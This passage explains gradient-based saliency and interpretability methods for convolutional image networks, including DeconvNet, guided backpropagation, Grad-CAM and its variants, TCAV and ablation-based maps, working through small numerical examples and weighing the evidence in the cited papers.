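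Luo and colleagues tested this prediction on artificial networks with 3-by-3 filters. The effective size grew as n to the power 0.56 (the predicted exponent was 0.5), and its share of the theoretical size shrank as n to the power −0.43 (predicted −0.5). To extend the theory to ReLU networks, they had to assume that the ReLUs switch on and off independently of the weights, which is not strictly true.

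Training enlarges the effective field. In a residual network for labelling street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 by 505 pixels. The effective field grew from about 100 pixels in diameter before training to about 150 afterwards, or from roughly 3 to 7 percent of the theoretical area. A second residual network, trained on CIFAR-10, had a theoretical field of 74 by 74 pixels, more than twice as wide as the images, but its effective field didn't cover a whole image. Both networks have skip connections, which the analysis predicts will make the effective field smaller, so the figures may not apply to other designs. *Spatially-Adaptive Filter Units for Compact and Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that AlexNet had larger effective fields in all three layers measured when it could learn where to place its filter weights.

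By default, the architecture gives a unit's map a bright centre that fades towards the edges, whatever the unit detects. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, saw the same fading in VGG-16 after replacing its filters with random ones. They conclude that the apparent focus of such maps comes from the architecture rather than from the picture or the learned weights.

### DeconvNet

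Another way to trace a unit back to the image is the deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, applied to a network much like AlexNet. Despite its name, it needs no training of its own, because it reuses the filters of the network under study:

1. Run a picture through the network. At every max-pooling step, record which position held the maximum. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
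2. Choose one activation and set all others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position recorded by the switch.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Filter: convolve with the same filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.
6. Repeat the last three steps for each layer down to the pixels.

For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine pictures in the validation set that activated it most strongly and projected each one back separately. In layer 2 they saw corners and combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 showed textures, such as mesh patterns and text. Layer 4 showed more class-specific features, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 showed whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

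The photographs alone could be misleading. The nine patches for one layer-5 feature map seemed to have little in common, but their reconstructions all emphasised the grass in the background.

The reconstructions also led to a better network. In AlexNet's second layer, Zeiler and Fergus saw aliasing, false patterns that arise when a filter samples a picture too coarsely. The first-layer filters moved four pixels at a time and responded mostly to very fine or very coarse detail, with little in between. Zeiler and Fergus therefore reduced these filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 pixels and the step from four pixels to two. The table shows the errors on the ImageNet validation set. Top-1 error counts pictures for which the network's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error counts those for which all of its top five guesses are wrong.

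| Single network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, rebuilt by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| With smaller filters and steps | 38.4% | 16.5% |

A combination of six networks, some of which also had larger middle layers, reached a top-5 error of 14.8 percent on the test set. AlexNet's creators had reached 16.4 percent with five networks trained on the same data.

The improvement shows that the pictures were useful, but it is weak evidence that they were accurate. The first-layer filters can be displayed without a DeconvNet, so only the aliasing was found with the new method. Halving the step also makes the first layer compute about four times as many positions, which might have helped by itself.

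Zeiler and Fergus checked this more directly by sliding a grey square across a picture and recording the total activation of the strongest layer-5 feature map. In the three examples they show, the activation dropped strongly when the square covered the region that appeared in the reconstruction. In a picture of a car, the reconstruction correctly showed that the feature map responded to some text on the car's body, but the class probability depended most on the wheel.

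### The difference lies in the ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues showed, layer by layer, that a DeconvNet computes almost the same thing as the gradient. Its flipped filters and switches exactly match the gradient's backward rules for convolution and max pooling. The two differ at the ReLU, where the DeconvNet ignores the ReLU's input and passes the backward signal wherever that signal is positive.

AlexNet also contains normalisation layers, which the proof doesn't cover. The DeconvNet passes the signal through these layers unchanged, and Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this makes little difference.

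*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy et al., 2014) combined the two ReLU rules into guided backpropagation, which passes a signal only if both the ReLU's input and the signal are positive. The table applies all three rules to the same four units.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal from above | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
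| Gradient | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the gradient rule gives a true derivative. Unit 2 is off, so a small change to its input has no effect, but the DeconvNet still passes the signal back through it. Unit 3 is on and lowers the output, but the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both block its signal.

Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation for a network without max pooling, where a DeconvNet has no switches to use. The DeconvNet still gave clear patterns for the first three layers, but not for higher ones. They explain that a unit in a higher layer responds to many different patterns, so no single image represents it, and the reconstruction needs information from a particular picture. Guided backpropagation gets this information from the record of which ReLUs were active. It also drops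 negative signals, because these come from units that lower the activation being visualised.

To compare the methods with switches, they replaced the strided convolutions with max pooling after training. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches. The DeconvNet failed without them and produced worse images than guided backpropagation with them. Because adding pooling after training might have disadvantaged the DeconvNet, they repeated the comparison on a network trained with max pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again produced cleaner images.

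He and Pugeault (2017), in *Deep saliency*, applied a DeconvNet-like method to deep units without an input image. They set one unit to a fixed value and repeated values instead of unpooling. Their network was a VGG-19 that they had retrained to predict where people look. After retraining, the patterns for deep units showed a centre that contrasted with its surroundings, as early theories of visual attention would suggest, while the first three pooling layers changed little. As a check, they fed one pattern back into the network. It activated its own unit, but some other units responded even more strongly, so the pattern was not specific to that unit.

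*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that guided backpropagation makes a pixel stand out only if some path from that pixel to the output has every ReLU active and every derivative positive. The map therefore shows evidence for the presence of features that support the output at every stage.

A drawback of guided backpropagation and the DeconvNet is that they lose evidence that passes through two negative steps. The function from the discussion of saturation, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has a slope of 1 at x = 0.5. The backward signal reaching its ReLU is −1, because the ReLU's output is subtracted from 1. Multiplying this by −1, the coefficient of x, correctly gives a gradient of 1. Both methods instead set the signal to zero at the ReLU and return 0, although the output depends only on x and f is not saturated there.

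Evidence against a class can disappear too. If the small network had the score 3a − b, its gradient would be (−1, 2, −3, 0). The modified rules both give (0, 3, −3, 0), which removes pixel 1 and overstates the influence of pixel 2. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still lists relatively high-resolution heatmaps as the main strength of both methods, but notes that, like plain gradients, they violate the sensitivity axiom.

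### Are the sharper pictures copies of the input?

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that guided backpropagation and DeconvNets produce clear pictures because they partly reconstruct the input image, which is in principle unrelated to the network's decision. Their main theorem concerns a randomly weighted network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer. If the convolutional layer has enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image for any chosen class.

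A two-pixel example shows why. Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two filters give a positive value on this patch, so the ReLU blocks the others. The two active filters add up to (2, 0), which has the same pattern as the patch. For the patch (0, 1), the active filters are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and their sum is (0, 2). The filters are the same for both patches, so all the information about the picture comes from which ReLUs were on.

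Guided backpropagation also drops the negative signals from the layer above, so the remaining active filters all add up. With many random filters, every class has enough positive connections to recover the patch. The plain gradient keeps the negative signals, so about half of the active filters are subtracted from the other half and only noise remains. A DeconvNet ignores which ReLUs were on, and without pooling it also gives noise. With max pooling, it behaves much like guided backpropagation, because the switches mostly select positions where the filter was active.

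Small filters matter here because recovering a small patch takes relatively few filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for 3-by-3 colour filters. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters gave a better guided-backpropagation picture than a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, even though the latter received a smaller image.

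They also tested a trained VGG-16. The plain gradient map changed greatly when they chose a different class score, while the DeconvNet and guided-backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. They confirmed this difference by measuring the average distance between the maps for two random classes over 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They then made a tiny change to a picture of a panda that caused the network to classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. Again, only the plain gradient map changed noticeably.

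These tests are stronger evidence against the sharper maps than for the plain gradient. The distance between plain gradient maps was also large in a VGG-16 with random weights. That network's class scores are meaningless, so the distance must be noise, and some of the distance in the trained network probably is too. The panda test has a similar weakness, because plain gradients can vary a lot between nearly identical pictures even when the predicted class stays the same.

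Mahendran and Vedaldi are less favourable to the plain gradient. They kept the image fixed and started the backward pass at the most active unit, at another unit chosen at random, or at a random mixture of units. All three methods, including the plain gradient, produced nearly the same map from each starting point, especially in deep layers. Nie and colleagues cite this paper to support their contrast between the methods, although it criticises all three. The two findings may be compatible if the plain gradient keeps highlighting the same region while its individual pixels change.

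Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the lack of change to the ReLU and pooling records from the forward pass, which influence the result more than the choice of unit does. This also weakens the layer-by-layer evidence from Zeiler and Fergus, who projected back only the images that most activated a feature map. Those images were already typical of the feature map, so even a method that copied parts of them would have produced typical patterns. Activation maximisation avoids this problem because it starts from noise and updates the ReLU and pooling states at every step.

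Defenders of the sharper maps can point out that guided backpropagation only partly reconstructs the image in a trained network. When Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into a random VGG-16 one layer at a time, each convolutional layer removed more of the picture from the map, while the fully connected layers made almost no difference. The map therefore depends on what the convolutional filters have learned, even if it doesn't explain the choice of class.

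The part of the picture that remains is often the main object. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the maps and a colour-based segmentation program to separate objects from their backgrounds in 4,276 ImageNet pictures. They measured the overlap with the true object by the same ratio as the ImageNet contest. With AlexNet, the plain gradient scored 57.1 percent and their version of guided backpropagation 55.6 percent. The DeconvNet scored 48.3 percent, barely more than the 46.3 percent for a fixed blob in the middle of the picture. Guided backpropagation thus locates objects no better than the plain gradient, despite its sharper edges.

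The case for using these methods on hidden units is stronger in the middle layers. Nie and colleagues mainly compared maps for different classes, but a map of what activates a layer-3 unit doesn't need to change with the class. Such a unit also depends on only part of the picture, so its map at least shows the right region. But to claim that this unit responds to the details shown within that region, a researcher would have to show that the map changes for another unit at the same position, or cover those details and check that the unit's activation falls.

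## Measuring how hidden layers affect the class score

To measure a hidden unit's influence on the class score, researchers run the backward pass from the score only as far as the unit's layer. This gives ∂S_c/∂h, the derivative of the score S_c with respect to each unit h in that layer.

The table shows these derivatives for the small network and the picture (1, 2, 0, 1).

| | Channel A | Channel B |
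|---|---|---|
| Value after the ReLU | (0, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 1) |
| Derivative of S | (0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

Raising A's second unit by 0.1 raises S by 0.3. B's second unit also has the value 2, but its derivative is 0 because max pooling discards it. B's first unit is the most active, but a small change to it affects S only a third as much as the same change to A's second unit.

### Splitting the pixel map by channel

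The pixel map is the sum of the hidden units' own pixel gradients, weighted by these derivatives:

∂S/∂x_i = Σ_h (∂S/∂h)(∂h/∂x_i)

Only two units have non-zero derivatives here:

- Channel A: 3 × (0, 1, −1, 0) = (0, 3, −3, 0)
- Channel B: 1 × (1, 1, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 0, 0)

The contributions through channels A and B add up to the same gradient as before, (1, 4, −3, 0). Pixel 1 affects the score only through channel B, and pixel 3 only through channel A. Pixel 2 has a gradient of 4, of which 3 comes through A and 1 through B.

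To compute one channel's share in a real network, a researcher sets the derivatives of all other channels to zero at the hidden layer and continues the backward pass to the pixels. This takes one partial backward pass per channel, so with hundreds of channels it makes sense to look only at the most influential ones. The shares can also reveal effects that are missing from the pixel map, because if two channels affect the score through the same pixel in opposite directions, their shares may cancel and leave the pixel blank.

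In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), Leino, Sen and colleagues used the two derivatives in this order. They took a picture that the VGG16 network classified as a sports car, found the two most influential units in a middle convolutional layer, and traced each back to the pixels. One unit's map showed a wheel and the other's showed the side of the car. A pixel map of the class score had mixed such parts together.

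### Grad-CAM

The most popular hidden-layer map is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed as a version of class activation mapping (CAM) that needs no special final layers. It works as follows:

1. Run the picture through the network and keep the feature maps A_k of the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every value in these maps.
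3. Average the derivatives over each map's Z positions to get one weight per map: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A_k,ij
4. Add up the weighted maps and set negative results to zero: L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the picture.

In PyTorch, the first four steps for a VGG network are:

```python
hidden = model.features[:n](image)        # step n is a ReLU
x = model.avgpool(model.features[n:](hidden))
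scores = model.classifier(x.flatten(1))
g, = torch.autograd.grad(scores[0, c], hidden)
alpha = g.mean(dim=(2, 3), keepdim=True)
cam = (alpha * hidden).sum(dim=1).relu()
```

In the small network, the weights are (0 + 3 + 0)/3 = 1 for channel A and (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3 for channel B. The map is (0, 2, 0) + (1, 0.67, 0.33), or about (1, 2.67, 0.33).

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because they expected its units to respond to whole parts of objects and retain information about position, which the fully connected layers lose. They added the ReLU because negative values probably belong to other classes, and the maps located objects less well without it. In networks where CAM applies, the derivative is the same at every position of a feature map and proportional to the map's weight in the class score, so Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM, apart from a constant factor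 and the ReLU.

On the ImageNet localisation test, Grad-CAM with VGG-16 failed on 46.4 percent of validation pictures when allowed five guesses. The plain gradient map with colour-based segmentation failed on 51.5 percent. CAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM, at 45.1 percent, but researchers had to change and retrain the network to use it, which made the network a worse classifier.

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with occlusion. Over 2,510 pictures, the average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Their conclusion that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods is too strong, since the comparison left out the plain gradient, and a correlation of 0.25 means that Grad-CAM and occlusion rank most regions quite differently.

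A more convincing example of Grad-CAM's usefulness is a classifier that the researchers trained to distinguish doctors from nurses. The maps highlighted faces and hair, and the researchers found that 78 percent of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 percent.

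In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so slightly that a person would not notice, and the network then gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99 percent. Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the two animals. The researchers regard this as robustness, but it also means that a clear map for a class is not evidence that the network gives that class a high probability.

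### What the averaging loses

Grad-CAM gives the third position in the small network a value of 0.33, although no unit there affects the score. It also gives the second position a value of 0.67 because of a B unit that max pooling discards. Grad-CAM makes both errors because it applies B's average derivative to every position in B.

HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying each activation by its own derivative before adding up the channels. The result is (0, 6, 0) + (3, 0, 0) = (3, 6, 0). These values sum to the score of 9 because this network has no biases.

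Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, calculate how much the averaging discards. They arrange the derivatives in a matrix G with one row per position and one column per channel. Replacing each column by its mean loses nothing if the derivative is the same at every position. This happens when global average pooling directly follows the layer, as in the last block of a ResNet, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map there. In the small network, however, the squared derivatives add up to 3² + 1² = 10 before averaging and only 3.33 afterward.

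Their own method uses a singular value decomposition, which writes G as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size, and keeps the largest few. They prove that no other matrix built from the same number of patterns is closer to G, but the closest matrix isn't always the best explanation. In the small network, the largest pattern alone keeps 9 of the 10 but gives the map (0, 6, 0), which omits channel B.

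They tested the methods on 859 brain scans with tumours and 1,401 photographs of everyday objects. The table shows the results of the pointing game, a test that measures how often the brightest point of the map lies inside the marked tumour or object.

| Method | Brain tumours | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 19.9% | 89.0% |
| HiResCAM | 25.4% | 91.4% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, last layer | 25.8% | 91.2% |
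| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 43.3% | 94.7% |

Averaging the gradients does little harm when objects are large, as in the photographs, where they covered 44 percent of the picture on average, but it does more when they are small, as with small tumours. HiResCAM also had better average insertion and deletion scores than Grad-CAM on both datasets, so its advantage isn't limited to locating objects. All these maps used the gradient of a probability, whereas Grad-CAM normally uses the gradient of the class score.

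### From a coarse grid to the picture

For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a grid of 14 by 14 positions, so each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Enlarging the map interpolates the values between cells, which makes it look smooth without adding information.

In the small network, stretching (1, 2.67, 0.33) over four pixels with the ends aligned gives about (1, 2.11, 1.89, 0.33). Pixel 4 gets a positive value, even though its derivative is zero and turning it black would not change the score.

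Enlarging the map also assumes that a hidden unit depends mainly on the pixels at the corresponding place in the picture. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) list this assumption among the limitations of their hidden-layer maps. It is usually reasonable, because convolutions preserve the layout of the picture and a unit depends most on the centre of its receptive field, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it. For example, a 3-by-3 filter whose only non-zero weight is in the middle of its right edge copies every value one position to the left. Ten such layers in a row would shift everything by ten positions, and the enlarged map would highlight the wrong place. Continuing the backward pass to the pixels would still identify the correct place.

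Small objects are the most common practical problem. An object that covers a fraction ρ of the picture covers about ρHW cells of an H-by-W grid. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that a map can't reliably point to an object covering fewer than about four cells, because the object may lie between the centres of neighbouring cells. The pituitary tumours in their scans covered 1.4 percent of the picture on average, which is 0.9 cells of an 8-by-8 grid. Grad-CAM's brightest point lay inside the tumour in 1.3 percent of these scans. With their own method, adding a layer with a 30-by-30 grid raised the rate from 7.3 to 27.7 percent.

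### Comparing layers

Earlier layers have finer grids, but their units are less specific to any class. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) compared several kinds of map at different depths in two networks.

They computed the plain gradient map of a hidden layer as for pixels, by taking the largest absolute derivative over the channels at each position. For the small network this gives (1, 3, 0). Another method, which they call linear approximation, multiplies each activation by its derivative and adds the products over the channels. This is HiResCAM without a ReLU, and it gives (3, 6, 0).

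The test was again the pointing game, on 4,952 photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset. The table shows each method's accuracy at its best layer and with its best weighted combination of layers.

| Method | ResNet-50, best layer | ResNet-50, combined | VGG-16, best layer | VGG-16, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 83.9% | 83.3% | 86.6% | 82.7% |
| Gradient times activation | 90.2% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
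| Grad-CAM | 90.3% | 90.5% | 86.6% | 80.6% |

Always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 69.6 percent, so the differences between methods matter more than they appear to beside such high percentages. On harder pictures, with a small object and at least one other kind of object, pointing at the centre scores 42.4 percent. On these pictures, the plain gradient scored 70.3 percent with ResNet-50, compared with 81.9 for gradient times activation and 82.3 for Grad-CAM.

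Rebuffi and colleagues write that combining layers consistently improves several methods. This is true of gradient times activation, but combining layers made the plain gradient slightly worse with ResNet-50 and clearly worse with VGG-16.

Grad-CAM worked well only at the last convolutional layer. At most earlier layers of ResNet-50, it did worse than pointing at the centre of the image. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to Grad-CAM averaging the derivatives over each feature map. In an early layer, a feature map may respond equally to a dog's fur and a cat's. The derivatives could still distinguish the two animals because they differ from place to place, but Grad-CAM replaces them with a single number for the whole map, so nothing specific to the class is left.

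The 2026 experiments support this explanation. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combined two layers using one weight per channel, accuracy on the brain scans fell from 20.5 to 18.7 percent. When the weights could differ between positions, it rose from 25.8 to 43.3 percent.

This calls for caution with studies that apply Grad-CAM throughout a network. For instance, *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning* (Muşat and Andonie, 2021) computes a Grad-CAM map at every layer and uses the entropy of the maps, a measure of their disorder, to describe how the network gathers information. In the early layers, the entropy may reflect Grad-CAM's averaging as much as the network.

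### Checkerboard noise

Hidden-layer gradients can also contain artifacts from stride-2 convolutions, which move the filter two positions at a time and which many networks use to shrink their feature maps. For example, a layer might apply the filter (1, −1) to a row of four hidden values, u_1 to u_4. With stride 2, the outputs are u_1 − u_2 and u_3 − u_4, and the derivative of their sum is (1, −1, 1, −1). With stride 1 there is a third output, u_2 − u_3, and the derivative is (1, 0, 0, −1). Stride 2 produces an alternating pattern because each value is multiplied by only one of the filter's weights. In two dimensions the pattern looks like a checkerboard.

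Herdt and colleagues tried three ways of removing it:

- **Backward hook:** shift the gradient by zero or one position in each direction and average the four versions. The network's predictions stay the same.
- **Forward hook:** run the convolution on four shifted copies of its input and average the outputs. This changes the predictions.
- **Bilinear surrogate:** replace the convolution with smooth shrinking between two stride-1 convolutions, and train these to reproduce the original output.

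The surrogate barely changed the accuracy of a ResNet-34 on ImageNet, from 73.3 to 73.1 percent, but the forward hook lowered it to 53.3 percent. Herdt and colleagues measured the noise with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values. The surrogate reduced the total variation of the plain gradient by an average of 12.6 percent across four networks, the backward hook by 19.5 percent and the forward hook by 21.8 percent. The reductions for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients were smaller.

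They also scored the maps by insertion and deletion, which track the class probability as pixels are restored or removed in the order the map ranks them. Higher insertion and lower deletion scores are better. The table shows each method's best result over all layers and repairs. For the first three methods, the best layer was always a hidden one. Grad-CAM used only the last convolutional layer of the original network.

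| Method | ResNet-34, insertion | ResNet-34, deletion | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.559 | 0.081 | 0.531 | 0.071 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.663 | 0.052 | 0.683 | 0.052 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.679 | 0.045 | 0.706 | 0.044 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.648 | 0.127 | 0.684 | 0.147 |

Herdt and colleagues conclude that hidden-layer maps perform better than both pixel maps and Grad-CAM. The DeepLIFT results for these two networks fully support this. The plain gradient also did better at a hidden layer than at the pixels, but it beat Grad-CAM only on deletion and was clearly worse on insertion. Choosing the best of many layers and repairs after seeing the scores also favors the other methods over Grad-CAM, which was tried only once.

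The best layer for a map depended on the score used. For the plain gradient in ResNet-34, the last of the network's four stages gave the best insertion result and the first gave the best deletion result.

Whether the checkerboard is noise is also debatable. In the example with four hidden values, averaging (1, −1, 1, −1) with a copy shifted by one position gives zero everywhere, yet raising u_1 does raise the sum. The pattern is a correct derivative, though it is hard to read. The deletion scores also suggest that the checkerboard is more than noise. With DeepLIFT, the surrogate improved insertion by 2.1 percent on average but worsened deletion by 11.8 percent, and the backward hook worsened deletion by 16.2 percent. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network does depend on some pixels more than on their neighbours.

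Their most useful example, which also uses DeepLIFT, comes from a network that marks tumours in pictures of tissue. The pixel map showed edges and noise, and the map of the last convolutional layer covered the whole tumour, which the network's output had already marked. With the surrogate, the first stage highlighted individual cell nuclei, and the next two stages highlighted structures that the cells formed.

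### From one picture to a whole class

All these maps explain one picture at a time. Leino and colleagues extend the hidden-layer derivative to groups of pictures with a measure they call distributional influence. The user makes three choices:

- **The slice** is the point at which to cut the network in two. The lower part h turns a picture x into hidden values z, and the upper part g turns these into the output.
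- **The quantity of interest** is the number to explain, such as the output for one class or the difference between two classes.
- **The distribution of interest** P is the set of pictures to explain, from a single picture to all pictures of a class.

The influence of unit j is its average derivative over these pictures:

χ_j = ∫ ∂g/∂z_j P(x) dx, with the derivative taken at z = h(x)

For a single picture, this is the ordinary derivative.

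The small network shows why an average over hidden units can be more informative than an average over pixels. For the picture (3, 0, 1, 0), both filters have their maximum in the first position, and the pixel gradient is (4, −2, 0, 0). For (1, 2, 0, 1), the gradient is (1, 4, −3, 0). Brightening pixel 2 would lower S for the first picture and raise it for the second, and the average of the two gradients describes neither picture. But the derivative of S with respect to a, the maximum of channel A, is 3 for both pictures, so the step from bright to dark is equally important in both even though its position differs.

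Leino and colleagues tested this on five randomly chosen ImageNet classes with VGG16. They set the units of the first fully connected layer to zero in order of influence and recorded how fast the output for the class fell. Ranking the units by their average influence for the class worked almost as well as ranking them separately for each picture. When they ranked pixels by Integrated Gradients, the average ranking did much worse than the separate ones. The output also fell faster when they removed units than when they removed pixels, but this comparison is less fair because one unit out of 4,096 can summarise a large part of the picture.

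They then kept only the units that raised a class's output most and those that lowered it most, and set the others to zero. The table compares the recall (the share of a class's pictures that the network recognised) under this selection with the recall under a selection based on average activation.

| Class | Whole layer | Selected by influence | Selected by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
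| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The selections by influence contained less than a quarter of the units, and as few as 1 percent were enough to match the whole layer. Precision stayed at 1.0, meaning that every picture these networks assigned to the class belonged to it. This matters because a network reduced to the units that matter for chainsaws would naturally label more pictures as chainsaws, so higher recall alone would be weak evidence. The researchers chose the number of units that gave the best recall for each class, which probably makes the gains look larger than they would be on new pictures. But they did the same for the selection by activation, which was worse for every class. This is good evidence that the derivative identifies important units better than activation does.

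A feature map's influence depends on the quantity of interest. When that quantity was the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score, the most influential feature map in a middle layer of VGG16 mostly highlighted the car's roof. In the small network, the derivatives of S − T are (0, 2, 0) for channel A and zero for all of channel B, because B adds the same amount to both scores.

### Directions that stand for concepts

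A concept such as "striped" may correspond to a combination of many units. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, therefore measure the derivative along a direction in the hidden layer. Their method is called TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, and random pictures for comparison.
2. Record the hidden layer's values for both sets, and train a linear classifier to separate them.
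3. Take the direction v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept and scaled to length 1. This is the concept activation vector.
4. For each picture of a class, compute the derivative of the class score along v, which is Σ_h v_h ∂S_c/∂h.
5. Report the share of pictures for which this derivative is positive.

Suppose v is 0.8 for A's second unit, 0.6 for B's first unit and 0 elsewhere. For the picture (1, 2, 0, 1), the derivative along v is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. Moving the hidden values slightly towards the concept raises S, so this picture counts towards the TCAV score.

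Step 4 distinguishes TCAV from checking whether the layer contains the concept. A linear classifier may perfectly separate striped pictures from others in a layer even if the rest of the network doesn't use that layer's stripe information. The derivative along v would then be zero.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, this test removed a misleading result that linked dots to zebras.

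The main TCAV experiment tried to establish whether a network relied on the object in a picture or on a caption. The researchers wrote captions such as "cab" into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. Accuracy on cabs stayed high for all four networks, so they had relied mainly on the object for that class. Accuracy on cucumbers varied between the networks, and the TCAV scores followed it closely.

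They then showed saliency maps of these networks to 50 people and asked how important the object and the caption were to the network. People correctly identified the more important one 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The maps were pixel maps made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, so the result doesn't directly apply to plain gradient maps or hidden-layer maps. The result also depends on how well people read the maps, since an accurate map can still be hard to interpret.

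One weakness of TCAV is that its score counts only whether a concept raises the class score, not by how much, so a concept that raises it by a tiny amount in every picture gets the maximum of 1. Another is that the concept's direction reflects anything the example pictures have in common. Kim and colleagues learned a "chief executive" concept from photographs and sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to it, and pinstripes ranked highest. A high TCAV score for "chief executive" might therefore measure the effect of suits.

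### Would removing the unit change the decision?

Every method so far in this section relies on derivatives, which describe small changes, but whether a unit is necessary depends on what would happen without it. Multiplying a unit's derivative by its value estimates the effect of removing it. The table compares this estimate with the actual result in the small network.

| Set to zero | Estimated fall in S | Actual fall in S |
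|---|---|---|
| A's second unit | 6 | 6 |
| B's first unit | 3 | 1 |
| B's first two units | 3 | 2 |
| All of channel B | 3 | 3 |

The estimate is wrong for B's first unit because max pooling replaces the lost 3 with the 2 next to it. Removing the whole channel leaves no value to replace the 3, so the estimate is right again.

Ablation-CAM therefore removes each feature map in turn and weights it by the resulting fall in the score, divided by the original score. In the small network, the score of 9 falls by 6 and 3, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the resulting saliency map is (1, 2, 0.33). Removing one map at a time can still miss important ones. Suppose the score is 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v), where the hidden values u and v are both 1. Both derivatives are zero, and removing either value leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

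DD-CAM, which Khadka and colleagues published in 2026, searches for a set of feature maps that is enough to preserve the prediction when all other maps are set to zero. The set must also be 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single map changes the prediction. The search method comes from delta debugging, which programmers use to find the part of an input that crashes a program. DD-CAM divides the maps into two groups and sets one group to zero. If the prediction stays the same, it discards that group and repeats the process with the rest. If it can't discard either group, it tries smaller groups. The final picture is a weighted sum of the remaining maps, enlarged as in Grad-CAM.

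In the small network, removing channel B leaves scores of 6 for S and 2 for T, so the network still predicts S. Removing channel A leaves both scores tied at 3. DD-CAM therefore keeps only A and produces the map (0, 2, 0). It omits channel B because B raises both scores equally, whereas Grad-CAM includes B because it raises the score for S.

A DD-CAM map can leave a region blank even though the network used it. If the network in the example with u and v predicts the class whenever the score is above 0.5, DD-CAM keeps only one of the two, and the order of the search determines which. Khadka and colleagues acknowledge that several minimal sets may exist and that their method finds only one.

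Their shortcut for networks with a single linear layer at the end is also less reliable than they state. It tests each map only once, and they say the result is still 1-minimal. But suppose three maps change the predicted class's lead over its only rival by +1, +1 and −1.5, which gives a lead of 0.5. Removing either of the first two would turn that lead into a deficit, so the shortcut keeps both. It then discards the third, which raises the lead to 2. Either of the remaining maps would now be enough alone, so the result is not 1-minimal.

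Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM with other methods on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, using a combined measure of faithfulness and simplicity. For convolutional networks with a linear final layer, DD-CAM scored 0.809 and Grad-CAM 0.801, but DD-CAM took about 64 times as long. The gap was larger for VGG networks (0.787 against 0.744) and very large for vision transformers (0.799 against 0.172). The score is partly higher for maps that highlight little, which favors DD-CAM because it looks for small sets. The measure also includes average drop, which Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues did not use because other researchers had found a flaw in it.

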